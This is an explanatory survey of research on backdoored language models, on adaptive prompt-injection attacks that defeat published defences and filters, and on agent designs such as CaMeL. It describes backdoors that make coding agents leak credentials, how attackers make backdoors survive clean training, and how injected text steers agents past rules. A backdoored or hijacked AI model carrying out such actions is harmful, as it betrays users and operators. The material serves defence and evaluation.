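Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner that can detect a backdoor without being given the trigger. Models memorise parts of their training data, and backdoored ones tend to repeat the poisoned examples. The scanner gets the model to produce fragments of these examples, then looks for phrases that take over the model's attention and make its output unusually predictable. Microsoft tested it on models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters and reports few false alarms. It works best when the trigger always produces the same response. A backdoor that makes a model write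 insecure code in many different ways is harder to find.

Other researchers have built large collections of poisoned models to compare detection methods. For *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) made about 800 models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. They assumed that the defender had the model and knew which bad behaviour to look for, but had no training data or clean copy of the model. Three methods that search automatically for harmful inputs found jailbreaks but never the planted trigger. A simpler method, which tried about 24,000 candidates one by one, picked out the trigger wherever the backdoor worked well, but the researchers had put the real trigger on the list. A defender could try every token in a model's vocabulary, but not every possible phrase.

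A test that reads only the model's weights, without running it, would be quicker. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) identified part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors tested in two small models. Attackers could train their models to evade the test so that the trigger no longer came first in its ranking. The method in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) is less exact. In two backdoored models released by other groups, it found phrases related to the trigger, but none of them activated the backdoor. An auditor might still learn from these phrases what to investigate.

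The US intelligence community's research agency, IARPA, began a programme on this problem in 2020. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) says that methods that look for odd patterns in the weights worked much better on small models than on large ones. Working backwards to find the trigger was more successful but took much more computing power. The programme also found that models can develop similar faults by accident, for example by learning to associate cows with grass, so a positive test does not prove that somebody attacked the model.

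### Training the backdoor away

The further training a developer does to adapt a base model sometimes weakens a backdoor. Souly and colleagues found that more pretraining on clean text slowly reduced the language-switching behaviour. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), a backdoor that worked more than 90 percent of the time stopped working after clean preference training, which teaches a model to favour the better of two answers. But preference training had almost no effect on the agent backdoors that Hu and colleagues planted in pretraining.

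*Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (Zhan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when a company unknowingly builds a coding agent on a backdoored model. The backdoor made the agent send passwords and other credentials to the attacker. At first it worked on all 100 test inputs. Training on clean examples of coding work reduced this to 7 to 20 percent, depending on the model. Reinforcement learning, in which the agent practised tasks and received rewards for good results, then changed these rates by no more than one percentage point.

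An attacker can also prepare a backdoor to survive this process. Zhan and colleagues did this with a 7-billion-parameter model before handing it over. After all the clean training, the backdoor still worked 76 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent without the preparation. The finished agents solved the same share of coding problems in both cases, so the company would have seen no difference in ordinary tests. Reese and colleagues conclude that nobody yet knows how to remove a backdoor completely without damaging the model. If a company has good evidence of a backdoor, replacing the model is safer than trying to train the backdoor away.

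Operators can limit the harm from an undetected backdoor. Hu and colleagues recommend running agents in isolation with few permissions, checking commands before they run and asking a person to confirm risky ones. These measures don't depend on recognising the trigger, which may be ordinary text that the operator can't block. They would do little against a backdoor that slants an answer or adds a subtle mistake to a program, because neither requires the agent to take a forbidden action.

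## Published defences retested by attackers who adapt

Developers often test a new defence against a fixed list of existing attacks, but a real attacker can keep changing an attack until it works. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) retested twelve published defences against attackers who adapt in this way. Most of the defences' developers had reported attack success rates near zero. In the retest, the rate rose above 90 percent for most of the defences.

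The researchers came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organisations. For each defence, they picked the attackers, automated or human, that they expected to do best. They allowed plenty of computing power because they wanted to know whether anyone could beat the defence at all, not how efficiently.

### Four types of defence

Three of the defences add text to the model's prompt. Spotlighting sets trusted text apart with special markers, Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the outside material, and RPO adds wording optimised against known jailbreaks. Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign instead train the model on examples of attacks. Protect AI's detector, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor are filters, separate classifiers that scan for hostile text.

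The other two defences rely on something the attacker supposedly doesn't know. Data Sentinel gives a model a secret key along with the outside text and flags the text if the model fails to repeat the key. MELON runs the agent again with a harmless request in place of the user's. If the agent takes any of the same actions in both runs, the outside text probably caused them.

Nasr and colleagues tested eight of the defences on AgentDojo, a public collection of simulated office and travel tasks for agents. AgentDojo comes with fixed attacks, so the researchers could test the same defence against both fixed and adaptive attacks. In the table, the agent uses Gemini 2.5 Pro for every defence except MetaSecAlign, which is a retrained version of Llama 3.3 70B.

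| Defence | Type | Success of a fixed attack | Success of adaptive attacks | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 30% | 100% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | Instructions | 28% | 99% | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Instructions | 21% | 95% | 73% |
| MetaSecAlign | Training | 5% | 96% | 73% |
| Protect AI | Filter | 15% | 90% | 39% |
| PromptGuard | Filter | 26% | 94% | 72% |
| Model Armor | Filter | 28% | 90% | 59% |
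| PIGuard | Filter | 0% | 71% | 39% |
| MELON | Secret marker | 0% | 89% | 58% |

MetaSecAlign's developers had reported that AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded 2 percent of the time, close to the 5 percent in the retest. Without their training, the same fixed attack worked on Llama 3.3 70B 35 percent of the time, so the training did protect against fixed attacks, as they said. But it lowered the success rate of adaptive attacks only from 100 to 96 percent.

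The four defences tested elsewhere did no better. Adaptive attacks succeeded 98 percent of the time against RPO and every time against Circuit Breakers and StruQ. They also got past Data Sentinel every time, although its developers had reported that it missed almost no attacks.

MELON's results show that secrecy gives a defence little protection. With Llama 3.3 70B as the agent's model, attacks succeeded 76 percent of the time when the attacker knew nothing about MELON and 95 percent when the attacker knew how it worked, which anyone can learn from the paper that introduced it.

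PIGuard held up best of the defences in the table, but the agent completed barely half as many ordinary tasks with it as without it. Nasr and colleagues say that all the filters substantially reduce usefulness. Their figures don't support this for PromptGuard, which lowered task completion by only two percentage points, though it also stopped very few attacks.

The test favoured attackers by showing them each filter's confidence score, which a company can hide. The researchers also left out defences such as CaMeL that fix an agent's plan before it reads outside text, because most of the attacks were certain to fail against such defences.

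### The human contest

More than 500 people took part in a contest with 40 challenges and $20,000 in prizes. Each challenge paired a user's ordinary task with a harmful one from AgentDojo. Participants planted text, watched how the agent responded and tried again. They beat every challenge without knowing whether a defence was in place.

The automated attacker had also tried 29 of the same combinations of task, model and defence. It succeeded in 69 percent of them, while at least one person succeeded in each. This comparison favours the people because it sets the combined successes of many participants against a single automated run. Only three participants tried all 29 combinations. The best of them succeeded in 75 percent, and the automated attacker did better than the other two.

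### Why a fixed test overstates safety

A fixed test measures resistance to known attacks, but an attacker can choose a new one. If developers built the defence using those attacks or similar ones, a good score mainly shows that the training or tuning worked against them, as with the defended Go programs. Even when a defence blocks 99 of 100 known attacks, an attacker who finds the remaining one can use it repeatedly.

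GPT-5 Mini is the retest's clearest example of a fixed attack understating a model's vulnerability. With no added defence, the fixed attack never worked, but adaptive attacks succeeded 75 percent of the time. Anyone relying on the fixed test would have thought the model needed no protection, and couldn't have compared the defences because the attack success rate was zero with every one. Under adaptive attack, Spotlighting reduced the rate to 47 percent, while PromptGuard left it at 75 percent.

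*Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) cites another retest, by Qiusi Zhan and colleagues (2025), in which adaptive attacks broke each of the eight defences tested more than half the time. The gap between fixed and adaptive attacks is sometimes smaller. In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026), the strongest fixed attack on each defence succeeded 21.7 percent of the time on average, compared with 41.8 percent for the strongest adaptive attack. Fixed tests also become too easy as models improve. According to OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026), the company's latest models had already reached the top of commonly used robustness tests, so OpenAI trained an automated attacker to find new flaws before release.

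### Thousands of copies of one trick

Companies now commonly use an automated attacker to collect successful attacks, then train the model to resist them. In November 2026, researchers at the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and the KTH Royal Institute of Technology reported a case where more attacks made a worse training set.

*PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) ran two existing automated attackers against Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, on 560 practice tasks. PISmith beat the model on 69 percent of the tasks and collected 7,132 successful attacks. RL-Hammer beat it on 33 percent and collected 4,282. The researchers trained one copy of the model on each set of attacks, then tested both copies with three unfamiliar attacks on 40 new tasks. The most successful of the three hijacked the copy trained on PISmith's larger set in 19 of the 40 tasks, and the copy trained on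 RL-Hammer's set in 11.

The likely reason is that many of the 7,132 attacks were the same trick reworded. An automated attacker that finds a working trick gets full reward for reusing it on the next task. Both programs have measures to encourage variety, but these are based on the attacks' text rather than their technique. RL-Hammer's developers found that it could satisfy its variety measures by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text.

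To check this explanation, He and colleagues had a language model describe the technique behind each successful attack, and built a catalogue from the descriptions. They then had a language model score, from 0 to 1, how fully the catalogue accounted for attacks from an unrelated source. On Qwen3-4B, the score for RL-Hammer's catalogue levelled off early at about 0.2, and the score for PISmith's also stopped improving. This fits the explanation, but nobody has compared the language model's scores with human judgement, and the researchers don't claim that repetition was the only cause. *AutoPI* (2026) also warns that training on a few techniques leaves a model exposed to the rest.

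### Rewarding variety

PIPETTE, the researchers' remedy, gives the automated attacker an extra reward for using a new technique:

extra reward = (1 if the attack works, 0 if it fails) × (1 − score for how fully known techniques explain it).

A successful attack with a score of 0.9 gets a reward of only 0.1, while one with a score of 0.2 gets 0.8. A failed attack gets no reward, so the attacker can't gain from writing novel nonsense. PIPETTE updates the catalogue every 25 training steps and keeps the old techniques in it, so reusing one brings little reward.

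He and colleagues repeated the comparison with a second model, Llama 3.1 8B, and a second training method, in which the model copies examples of good behaviour. The table shows how many of the 40 tasks the worst of the three attacks hijacked.

| Model and training method | RL-Hammer's attacks | PISmith's attacks | PIPETTE's attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 11 | 19 | 8 |
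| Qwen3-4B, copying examples | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, reinforcement learning | 10 | 11 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, copying examples | 6 | 8 | 2 |

PISmith's set was larger than RL-Hammer's for both models and gave worse results in three of the four rows, but in two of those the difference was only one or two tasks. The evidence against the larger set therefore comes mostly from the first row. PIPETTE collected the most attacks, 8,299 on Qwen3-4B, and gave the best result in every row, so a large set does no harm in itself. The training method also mattered. Training by copying examples made both models harder to hijack, but they then completed fewer ordinary tasks.

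PIPETTE's own training method is meant to avoid that loss by teaching the agent to check, before each action, whether outside text contains instructions and whether the action serves the user's request. After training, Qwen3-4B completed 65 percent of ordinary tasks, up from 62 percent. Against three other models trained this way, attackers that revised their text over about 250 attempts succeeded in 0 to 10 percent of the 40 tasks. For one of these models, GPT-OSS-20B, the stronger attacker succeeded in 37 tasks before training and 4 afterwards.

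The test was small, and the researchers chose its 40 tasks because simple attacks had already worked on them, so the rates don't estimate how often attacks would succeed in general. The attacker was a small language model whose instructions contained nothing about PIPETTE, and no people took part. Nobody has yet reported attacking PIPETTE the way Nasr and colleagues attacked the twelve earlier defences.

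### Making attacks more expensive

A defence can be worth having even if someone can beat it. If an attack takes weeks instead of minutes, many attackers will give up, and the company will have more chances to notice the rest. The human contest offers some support for this. On the task used to test MELON, 11.1 percent of submissions beat Gemini 2.5 Pro in its reasoning mode without the defence, and 0.4 percent with it. Nasr and colleagues accept that filters can stop unsophisticated attackers.

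Anthropic's layered classifiers provide stronger evidence. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a monitor that uses very little compute reads the model's internal values during every conversation. It passes about 5.5 percent of conversations to a larger classifier, which reads the question and answer together. The system refused only 0.05 percent of ordinary traffic.

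Anthropic paid outsiders to look for universal jailbreaks, meaning methods that got detailed answers to all eight dangerous questions in a set. They found four against an older version of its defence, after an average of 27 hours each, and one against its successor, after 100 hours. Nobody found one against the final version in about 1,700 hours.

That result is encouraging but not conclusive. Participants in the paid programme had also found no universal jailbreak in an intermediate version, but experts outside the programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools. Lesser but still serious weaknesses were rare in every version. The testers found 13 in 695,000 attempts on the older system and one in 198,000 on the final one. If the final system had the same rate of weaknesses as the older one, they would have expected to find about four, and would have found one or none by chance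 about 12 percent of the time.

Costs also differ greatly between companies. In July 2026, Timm, Struppek and colleagues estimated in *AI Security Leaderboard* that finding a universal jailbreak cost about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. They found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and recommend layered safeguards to the other developers. Their test left out attacks that adapt to the target, so they present it as a minimum standard that a model can pass without being secure.

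Making jailbreaks hard to find protects a system less if attackers can share them. One person may spend 100 hours finding a jailbreak, and thousands of others may then each copy it in a minute unless the company notices and blocks it.

### Judging a claim that a model is hardened

A company may announce that its model has withstood thousands of attacks. In *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, Zorz (2026) suggests asking how many of them were the same attack. The company would give readers more information by reporting the number of distinct techniques and the results of a test on techniques it kept out of training.

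Results also depend on who attacked and how hard they tried, which the word "adaptive" doesn't specify. In tests by He and colleagues, adaptive attackers beat an 8-billion-parameter version of MetaSecAlign in at most 5 of 40 tasks. In tests by Nasr and colleagues, they beat the 70-billion-parameter version 96 percent of the time. The models differ, and the smaller one was hard to hijack even without the defensive training, but the attackers in the second test were also much stronger. A useful report therefore states what the attackers knew, how many attempts they had and whether they included skilled people. It also gives results for the same model without the defence, since a low attack success rate may not be due to the defence at all.

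An agent that refuses everything is safe from planted instructions but useless. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) proposes reporting how much useful work the agent still does, how often it asks the user for approval and how much delay the defence adds. Human reviewers should also check a sample of the results, because Nasr and colleagues found that attackers can fool both the model and the automated graders.

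A defence that survives a thorough test may still be broken later. The evidence is stronger when the defence doesn't depend on a model's judgement. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), an adaptive attacker tried to extract secrets protected by nine defensive setups. It eventually broke every setup that relied on the model to protect itself. When ordinary application code checked each answer before the user saw it, no secret leaked in 15,000 attacks. Keeping known secrets out of answers is a narrow task, though, and code can't as easily check whether an agent is following the right person's instructions.

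## CaMeL: an agent design that assumes the model can be fooled

Most of the defences that adaptive attackers broke relied on a model to recognise or ignore hostile text. CaMeL, short for "Capabilities for Machine Learning", is an agent design that assumes any model reading outside text may obey an attacker, and limits what that model can do. Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich published it in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025).

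The design builds on *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023), which proposed splitting an assistant into two language models. A planning model takes the user's request and can use tools but never receives outside text, which goes to a reading model that has no tools. CaMeL adds an interpreter, ordinary software that carries out the plan, records where each piece of data came from and checks every action against rules.

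### One request, step by step

Suppose a user asks an assistant to find Bob's address in his last email and send him the budget file. The planning model receives only this request and the descriptions of the available tools. It writes a short program in a restricted version of Python, and the interpreter runs it.

| Step in the program | What does the work | What the interpreter records |
|---|---|---|
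| Fetch Bob's last email | Email tool | The text comes from outside |
| Find Bob's address in the email | Reading model | The address comes from the email, so it also comes from outside |
| Fetch the budget file | Storage tool | The file is private, and only certain people may read it |
| Send the file to the address | Email tool, if the rules allow it | The attempt and its result |

The planning model doesn't have the address when it writes the last step, so it uses a placeholder, and the interpreter fills in the value. The program also specifies the type of answer the reading model should return, in this case an email address.

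The interpreter keeps its records as labels, called capabilities, attached to each value. Before sending the file, it checks the labels against the rule for sending. A rule might let the message go to a known, trusted address but require the user's approval for any other (Willison, 2025, *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*).

Suppose an attacker has planted instructions in the email. An instruction to forward the whole mailbox fails, because the program has no step that does so and the reading model has no tools. An instruction to replace Bob's address with the attacker's may fool the reading model. If it does, an assistant with only the two models would send the file to the attacker. CaMeL's rule stops this, unless the user approves the unfamiliar address.

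The rule can't detect that the address is false. If Bob had written from a new address of his own, the interpreter would have shown the same question.

### What can still go wrong

Planted text can still corrupt the information an agent passes on. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) give the example of an assistant that sends the day's schedule to the user's boss. Text hidden in the calendar can change what the message says, though not who receives it. Tallam and Miller (2025) point out in *Operationalizing CaMeL* that a summary might also repeat a planted instruction to the user, who might then follow it.

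An attacker may also influence which part of the program runs. If the program pays a bill when an email says it is due, a false email can trigger the payment. Researchers call this branch steering. The attacker can choose only between actions that the planning model has written into the program, but one of them may be harmful.

Some plans give outside text much more control over the agent. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) tested CaMeL on a task where the user told the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it precisely. The planning model wrote a program that could use any of the tools, depending on the file's contents. With CaMeL's rules switched off, attackers could control the agent through the file.

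The interpreter's labels can be incomplete too. Suppose a program changes a variable only when an account balance is low. An unchanged variable then reveals that the balance isn't low, but CaMeL labels the variable as secret only if it changes. Garby and colleagues show that a program could use this gap to leak information past the rules. An attacker can't write the program, which limits the danger, but the planning model might create such a leak by accident.

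### The guarantee and its assumptions

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) defines CaMeL's main guarantee as keeping an agent's tool calls within a plan that depends only on the user's request and other trusted information, such as tool descriptions. Outside data can decide which branch of the plan runs but can't add a new one. The interpreter also checks each call against the rules. CaMeL therefore limits the agent's actions but does not guarantee that its answers are true.

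The guarantee depends on several assumptions:

- The user's request contains no hostile text. A user who pastes in text from an attacker's website puts it in front of the planning model.
- The tool descriptions are genuine, because the planning model reads them too.
- Every action goes through the interpreter. Copilot leaked data when a browser loaded an image in its answer, so a CaMeL agent would have to treat displaying such an image as an action.
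- The rules are right, and the interpreter labels every value correctly.
- A single agent does the whole task.

Peters-Gill and colleagues demonstrated the problem with a team of three agents, each protected by CaMeL but with no rules set. They asked the team to send a colleague a summary of job applicants. An instruction planted in the applicant database ended up in the summary, which the coordinating agent included in its request to the messaging agent. The messaging agent's planning model treated the whole request as coming from its user, so it also emailed the data to an outside address.

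The researchers' fix, multi-CaMeL, keeps instructions separate from data when passing them between agents. They tested it with five models on a version of AgentDojo adapted for teams of agents. Attacks succeeded 12.9 percent of the time on average without CaMeL, 0.2 percent when each agent used CaMeL separately, and never with multi-CaMeL.

CaMeL also has no formal proof that its interpreter enforces the rules correctly. According to Garby and colleagues, its designers called proving this a "crucial direction" for further work.

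### Results on AgentDojo

*AgentDojo* (2024) introduced 97 ordinary tasks involving email, banking, Slack messages and travel, along with 629 security tests. Each security test pairs an ordinary task with something an attacker wants the agent to do. Later versions have 949 of these tests.

Several groups have reported results for CaMeL. In *Indirect Prompt Injections*, Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025) compare the GPT-4o figures published by CaMeL's designers with results from their own test of an undefended agent. *SecureClaw* (2026) introduces a rival design and reports a test of an adapted version of CaMeL. In *CaMeLoT*, Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026) ran the ordinary tasks without attacks.

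| Source and tasks | Model | Tasks completed with CaMeL | Comparison | Successful attacks on CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bhagwatkar and colleagues, all tasks | GPT-4o | 53.6% | 83.0% without a defence | 0% |
| *SecureClaw*, all tasks | Not given | 29.9% | 60.8% with SecureClaw | 0 of 629 |
| Nikolaou and colleagues, all tasks | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 50.5% | None | Not tested |
| Garby and colleagues, banking | GPT-5.2 | 37.5% | 66.7% with CaMeL's rules off | 0 of 231 |
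| Garby and colleagues, banking | MiMo-v2.5 | 37.5% | 70.8% with CaMeL's rules off | 0 of 357 |

CaMeL stopped every attack in these tests but made the agent much less useful. The exact loss of usefulness is uncertain because the tests used different models and versions of the software, and a rival's adapted version may understate how well CaMeL can perform.

The banking results suggest the rules cause much of the loss. With the rules off, the agent finished nearly twice as many ordinary tasks, and only 5 of 622 completed attack runs succeeded. In about two-thirds of the banking tests, the attacker needed an action that a normal plan for the user's task would never include, so separating planning from reading was generally enough. The rules matter in the remaining tests, where the plan already contains an action the attacker can misuse.

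Stopping every attack on AgentDojo isn't strong evidence of security by itself, because the benchmark uses a fixed set of attacks. Bhagwatkar and colleagues also stopped them all with a much simpler defence, in which a model removes suspicious instructions from outside text, and their agent completed 74.1 percent of tasks. But that model has to recognise an attack to stop it, so a new attack may fool it. The stronger evidence for CaMeL's security is that many attacks fail even when they fool the reading model.

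CaMeL also uses more tokens and takes longer to run. Debenedetti and colleagues report that the median task takes 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens with CaMeL as without it. In *ToolFence*, which introduces another rival design, Li, Cao and Xiao (2026) found that CaMeL took 12.95 times as long as usual on a subset of tasks, while their own system took 1.63 times as long.

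### Simpler ways to limit an agent

Many agents don't need a system as elaborate as CaMeL. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues hold that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any harmful action. They think general-purpose agents built on current language models are unlikely to meet this standard reliably, so they recommend more limited agents. They describe six design patterns for such agents, including CaMeL's approach.

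| Pattern | How it limits the agent | What an attacker may still be able to do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model chooses from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Very little through outside text |
| Plan then execute | The model chooses all the actions before reading outside text | Change the details of an action, such as the text of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate, restricted model reads each document and gives a limited answer, such as yes or no | Get a document misclassified |
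| Dual LLM | One model plans and another reads outside text | Change a value that the plan uses, such as an address |
| Code then execute | The model writes a complete program before reading outside text, as in CaMeL | Change a value, unless a rule prevents its use |
| Context minimisation | The system deletes the user's prompt once it is no longer needed | Influence the model through any text that remains |

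A customer service chatbot, for example, may only need to send people a link to their last order or direct them to the right settings page. An action selector can do both without reading text from a stranger's website.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) offers a quicker test. Within one session, an agent should have at most two of these three properties:

- It processes untrustworthy input.
- It can access sensitive systems or private data.
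- It can change something or communicate with the outside world.

An agent that needs all three should not act without supervision, such as a person's approval. The assistant that sends Bob's file needs all three because it reads an email, opens a private file and sends that file out. Under Meta's rule, a developer could restrict the assistant to known recipients or have the user check each message. CaMeL can be more selective because it labels each value separately, so the same assistant could send one file automatically and ask for approval before sending another.

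Meta's rule is easier to apply, but it does not cover every harm. An agent without access to private data could still send spam, and one that can't act could still give the user false information. Meta accepts both limits and recommends using the rule alongside other protections.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) also recommends limits outside the model. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published on 8 December 2025, David C, one of its technical directors, calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program that an outsider tricks into using powers the outsider lacks. He thinks prompt injection, unlike SQL injection in databases, may never have a complete fix, and cites CaMeL and the design patterns as ways to limit the damage.

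He suggests reducing a model's permissions to those of whoever wrote the text it is reading. A model reading a stranger's email could then do only what that stranger could do. He also advises developers to log failed tool calls, because attackers often need several attempts to refine an attack. If a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, he says, it may be a poor use for a language model.

### Rules, approvals and unpredictable tasks

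CaMeL works only if somebody writes its rules and keeps them up to date. Tallam and Miller warn that a large organisation with hundreds of tools could end up with duplicate and inconsistent rules. They recommend a set of rules that different tools can reuse for common cases, such as sharing files only within the company. Somebody would still have to decide who may see what. Willison is wary of leaving this to users, since even he struggles with the permission system of Amazon's cloud service.

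Strict rules also block harmless work. In the test by Nikolaou and colleagues without attacks, CaMeL and their extended version of it each blocked 17 of the 97 ordinary tasks.

Asking the user can save some of these tasks, but people who see too many requests may start approving them without reading. Li and colleagues note that users accept the vast majority of permission requests. Tallam and Miller would allow low-risk actions such as listing calendar events after a basic check, and reserve the strictest approval for actions such as sending money. This should mean fewer requests, but a tired user could still approve the attacker's address in the example of Bob's file.

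The hardest tasks for CaMeL are those where the agent can't know what to do until it has read something. For example, a website might email the user a login code with instructions for entering it. The agent has to follow those instructions to finish the task, even though they come from outside. If the planning model didn't include this step, CaMeL's program can't add it later.

In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) adapted CaMeL to agents that operate a computer through its screen, where a window or message may appear unexpectedly. Their planning model wrote programs in advance, with about 40 branches on average to cover what might happen, compared with about four for AgentDojo tasks. The agents kept up to 57 percent of the performance of leading models on OSWorld, a test of ordinary computer tasks.

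Those agents were still vulnerable to branch steering. In one attack, a fake cookie notice inside an advertisement led the agent to click through to the attacker's website. CaMeL's rules are hard to apply here because a click at a particular point on the screen could close a notice, delete a file or open a malicious page.

### Newer designs in 2026

Nikolaou and colleagues extended CaMeL to create CaMeLoT. They started from code that Google Research had published and added a check of the whole plan before any tool runs. The check enforces rules about the order of actions, such as requiring approval before a security agent disconnects a computer from the network. If a plan breaks a rule, the planning model receives an explanation and can try again. CaMeLoT could fully check 22 of 28 AgentDojo rules in advance, while others depended on information available only while the plan runs.

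ToolFence, by Li and colleagues, lets the agent add to its plan during the task. When the agent proposes an action that its current permissions don't cover, a separate model decides whether the user's request calls for that action. With the model Qwen3-max, ToolFence reduced the success rate of AgentDojo's attacks from 21.2 percent to zero and lowered the completion rate for ordinary tasks by only 2 percentage points. The extra flexibility weakens security, because an attacker who fools the reviewing model may be able to get a harmful action approved.

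Garby and colleagues built an agent with a computer-checked proof that its interpreter tracks information correctly. Its plan can explicitly mark a piece of outside data as trusted, which allows some useful tasks that CaMeL's rules block. The agent completed about as many banking tasks as CaMeL did without its rules, and attacks succeeded in only 2 of 1,296 runs. In both runs, the user had asked the agent to make the payment described in a file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents.

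## How to divide effort between the two kinds

A company that deploys an AI system can spend its security budget on repairing its own product, on limits outside the model such as CaMeL's, or on making the model harder to fool. Two short calculations help compare these choices, using probabilities and losses invented for illustration.

### One hundred firms

Suppose 100 firms each use an AI system, and a successful attack costs a firm one unit of money. If the systems have separate flaws, each firm has its own 1 percent chance of a successful attack in a given year. If the systems share one weakness, attackers have a 1 percent chance of finding a method that works on all 100, and every firm then loses one unit in the same year.

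expected loss from separate flaws = 100 × 0.01 × 1 = 1 unit a year

expected loss from the shared weakness = 0.01 × 100 = 1 unit a year

| | Separate flaws | Shared weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss in a year | 1 unit | 1 unit |
| Chance of no loss | 37% | 99% |
| Chance of losing more than 5 units | 0.05% | 1% |
| Chance of losing all 100 units | Practically zero | 1% |
| Expected loss after one firm repairs its own code | 0.99 units | 1 unit |

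An insurer that covers 100 firms and has enough in reserve to pay five claims would run short in about one year in 1,900 if claims came only from separate flaws. If attackers exploited the shared weakness, all 100 firms would have claims, and the reserve would cover only five of them.

Repairing one firm's code does not fix the shared weakness. Even a firm that stopped using AI would only reduce the worst loss from 100 units to 99. A model maker that halved the chance of the shared attack would reduce the average annual loss by half a unit, as much as 50 firms would by each repairing a separate flaw.

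A single firm has little reason to care about the difference, because it faces a 1 percent chance of losing one unit either way. The difference matters to anyone who has to deal with all 100 failures at once, such as an insurer or a government.

The example exaggerates how evenly a shared weakness affects different systems. In Gray Swan's contest, some models were far harder to attack than others. If the shared attack worked on only 30 of the 100 systems, the expected loss would fall to 0.3 units. The worst loss would be 30 units, still far more than separate flaws are likely to cause in any one year.

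### Depending on one supplier

Security specialists argued about the same problem when most computers ran Windows. Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues (2003) warned in *CyberInsecurity* that a single attack could reach most of the world's computers because they had the same flaws. Two worms, Nimda and Slammer, had already spread quickly between Windows machines. Keeping spare computers protects against random breakdowns, but not against an attack on a flaw that the spares also have. Geer and colleagues therefore wanted organisations to use more than one operating system. A trade association that had long campaigned against Microsoft's dominance published the report, but said they had reached their conclusions independently.

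Schneier, who co-wrote that argument, later found three faults in it in *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture* (2010). First, the Storm worm had infected at most 10 million of more than a billion possible victims, partly because computers with the same operating system had different firewalls, settings and updates. Second, variety costs money, and experts can protect one system better than less skilled staff can protect two. Third, two systems provide little variety, and a network that uses both is open to attacks on either. Schneier still thought dependence on one system was dangerous, but considered it more important to protect the systems people already had.

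A workshop for the US Air Force had already concluded that uniformity helps against some kinds of attack and hurts against others. The Air Force planned to put virtually the same software on all its new desktop computers. According to *Homogeneous Enclave Software Vs Controlled Heterogeneous Enclave Software* (Schneider, 2008), the experts advised it to go ahead, because specialists could set up one standard configuration carefully and they believed that most attacks exploited bad configurations. But uniformity would also make attacks on flaws in the shared code more damaging, so the experts recommended software that arranges its memory differently on each machine. That would not stop a planted instruction in plain English, because its effect doesn't depend on how the computer arranges its memory.

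Having many customers rely on one supplier helps when a repair exists, as when Microsoft fixed Copilot for all its customers at once. It helps less with a shared weakness. The supplier can give every customer a more resistant model on the same day, but attackers who find a way past the new training can use that method against all of them.

Relying on one algorithm can do harm even without an attack. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) models two firms that each hire one person. Each firm can rank the candidates itself or use a more accurate shared ranking. Under certain conditions, each firm does better with the shared ranking whatever the other does, yet both would hire better people on average if both made their own rankings. When both use the shared ranking, the firm that hires second often has to take its second choice, without a fresh judgement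 of the remaining candidates.

*Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) reaches a less worrying conclusion. In the hiring market it models, a shared algorithm does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare. Neither study includes an attacker, so both are more informative about the everyday harms of dependence than about security.

### How alike language models' errors are

Buying models from different companies spreads the risk only if the models fail on different inputs. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' wrong answers to multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, with 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had chosen at random among the wrong answers. On another, with 349 models, they chose the same wrong answer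 42 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent at random. Models from the same company made more similar mistakes, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

Comparing models in pairs can understate the chance that all of them fail together. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models from 21 providers on mathematics problems. All 67 failed on 5.2 percent of the problems, while the similarity between pairs of models predicted only 2.3 percent. The 5.2 percent is only 17 problems, so the true rate could plausibly be between 3 and 8 percent.

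Asking several models and taking the most common answer does not necessarily help. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models was right 84.3 percent of the time, compared with 90.5 percent for the best single model. For 98.4 percent of the questions, at least one model was right, but the models that were wrong tended to choose the same wrong answer.

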